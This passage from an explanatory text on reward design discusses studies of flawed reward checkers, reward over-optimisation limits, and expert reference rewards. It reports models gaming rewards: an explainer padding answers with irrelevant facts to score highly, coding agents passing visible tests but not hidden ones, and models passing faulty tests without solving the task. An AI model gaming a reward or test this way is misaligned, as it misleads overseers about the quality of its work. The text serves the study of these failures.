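Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect exactly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a language model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which facts determined each decision, and therefore the true score of every explanation. They then trained the model with flawed checkers and tracked the true score separately.

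One checker rewarded explanations for citing enough facts to settle the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant facts. After 150 training steps, the model's average score from this checker was 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Someone who saw only the checker's score would have thought training had gone well. One explanation cited eight facts when only three mattered. Training on the exact score for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

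Other flaws did no harm. A checker that couldn't distinguish between closely related facts still trained good explanations, because it mostly ranked the explanations correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a checker adds the same constant to every answer's score. All the scores are wrong, but the highest-scoring answer is still the best one, however many answers the search tries. Whether an imperfect reward fails under stronger optimisation therefore depends on whether its errors favour bad behaviour that the learner can reach.

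Arunkumar and colleagues used three measurements to predict the type of failure before full training, although the amount of damage varied between setups. They prepared explanations of varying quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two, counting ties as half. This rate was 20.8% for the checker that ignored irrelevant facts. They also measured whether a checker's scores were too high or too low on average, and ran a short pilot to see how often the reward reached its maximum. The audit relied on the exact score to determine which explanation was worse. Without an exact score, people would have to judge the prepared examples, much as the designer of the cup task could compare a clean run with E.

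The amount of preference data also limits how much optimisation is safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies rewards learned from M comparisons and measures optimisation by K, the statistical distance between the trained model's behaviour and its starting behaviour. The possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no dependable gain and may make the model worse, a pattern that Gao and colleagues had described in 2023.

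Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the possible improvement by about 41%. The rule closely fitted experiments in which a large reward model supplied the preferences for smaller ones. The rule doesn't apply directly to reward code, because the theory assumes that knowing the value of one answer doesn't help predict the value of another, whereas a spill penalty applies to every spill. But it suggests that a few dozen ranked runs can't justify unlimited training.

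Some evidence also suggests that more capable models cheat less. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents of all abilities did well on the tests they could see, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on those tests and on hidden ones, though the gap never reached zero. This seems to conflict with Rajan's finding that a stronger model more often passed faulty tests without solving the task. The results probably differ because Rajan asked the models to exploit the tests, while the agents in *SpecBench* were trying to build working software. Greater ability makes both honest and dishonest solutions easier. An agent trained only on reward code is more like Rajan's models, since nothing in its training favours an honest solution over a dishonest one that scores higher.

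A designer can reduce the risk by testing each reward with the strongest learner available and repeating the test whenever the learner changes. These tests can reveal failures that today's learners can find, but not those that only a better learner would find.

### What an expert's reward would have added

An expert's reward can score any run the simulator can produce, so nobody would have needed to imagine E in advance. If the expert's reward included a collision penalty, a researcher could have scored thousands of varied runs with both rewards and looked at the ones where they differed most. This would have largely made up for having only a finite set of comparisons. The runs would still have to include some collisions, just as the transitions used to calculate EPIC had to include the place where the mirage reward differed from the true one.

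A reference would also have exposed many shared misreadings, because the expert wrote it separately from the generated code and metric. In the door-closing task, even the benchmark's one-line success test contradicts the faulty description. But a reference doesn't help if the expert made the same mistake, as in the kettle task, where everyone left out the water.

An expert's reward would have helped only with the unstated requirements the expert knew about. For example, no one could have worked out GT Sophy's term for blame in collisions from "good sportsmanship" alone. Similarly, any reward written before this morning would leave out the varnished floor.

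With an expert's reward, researchers could have noticed when an agent's score on the generated reward kept rising while its score on the expert's fell. This would not have solved the problem of stronger optimisation, because an expert's reward is also a short program with its own flaws. One expert's reward penalised force too little to stop an assistive robot from pressing dangerously hard on a patient's arm.
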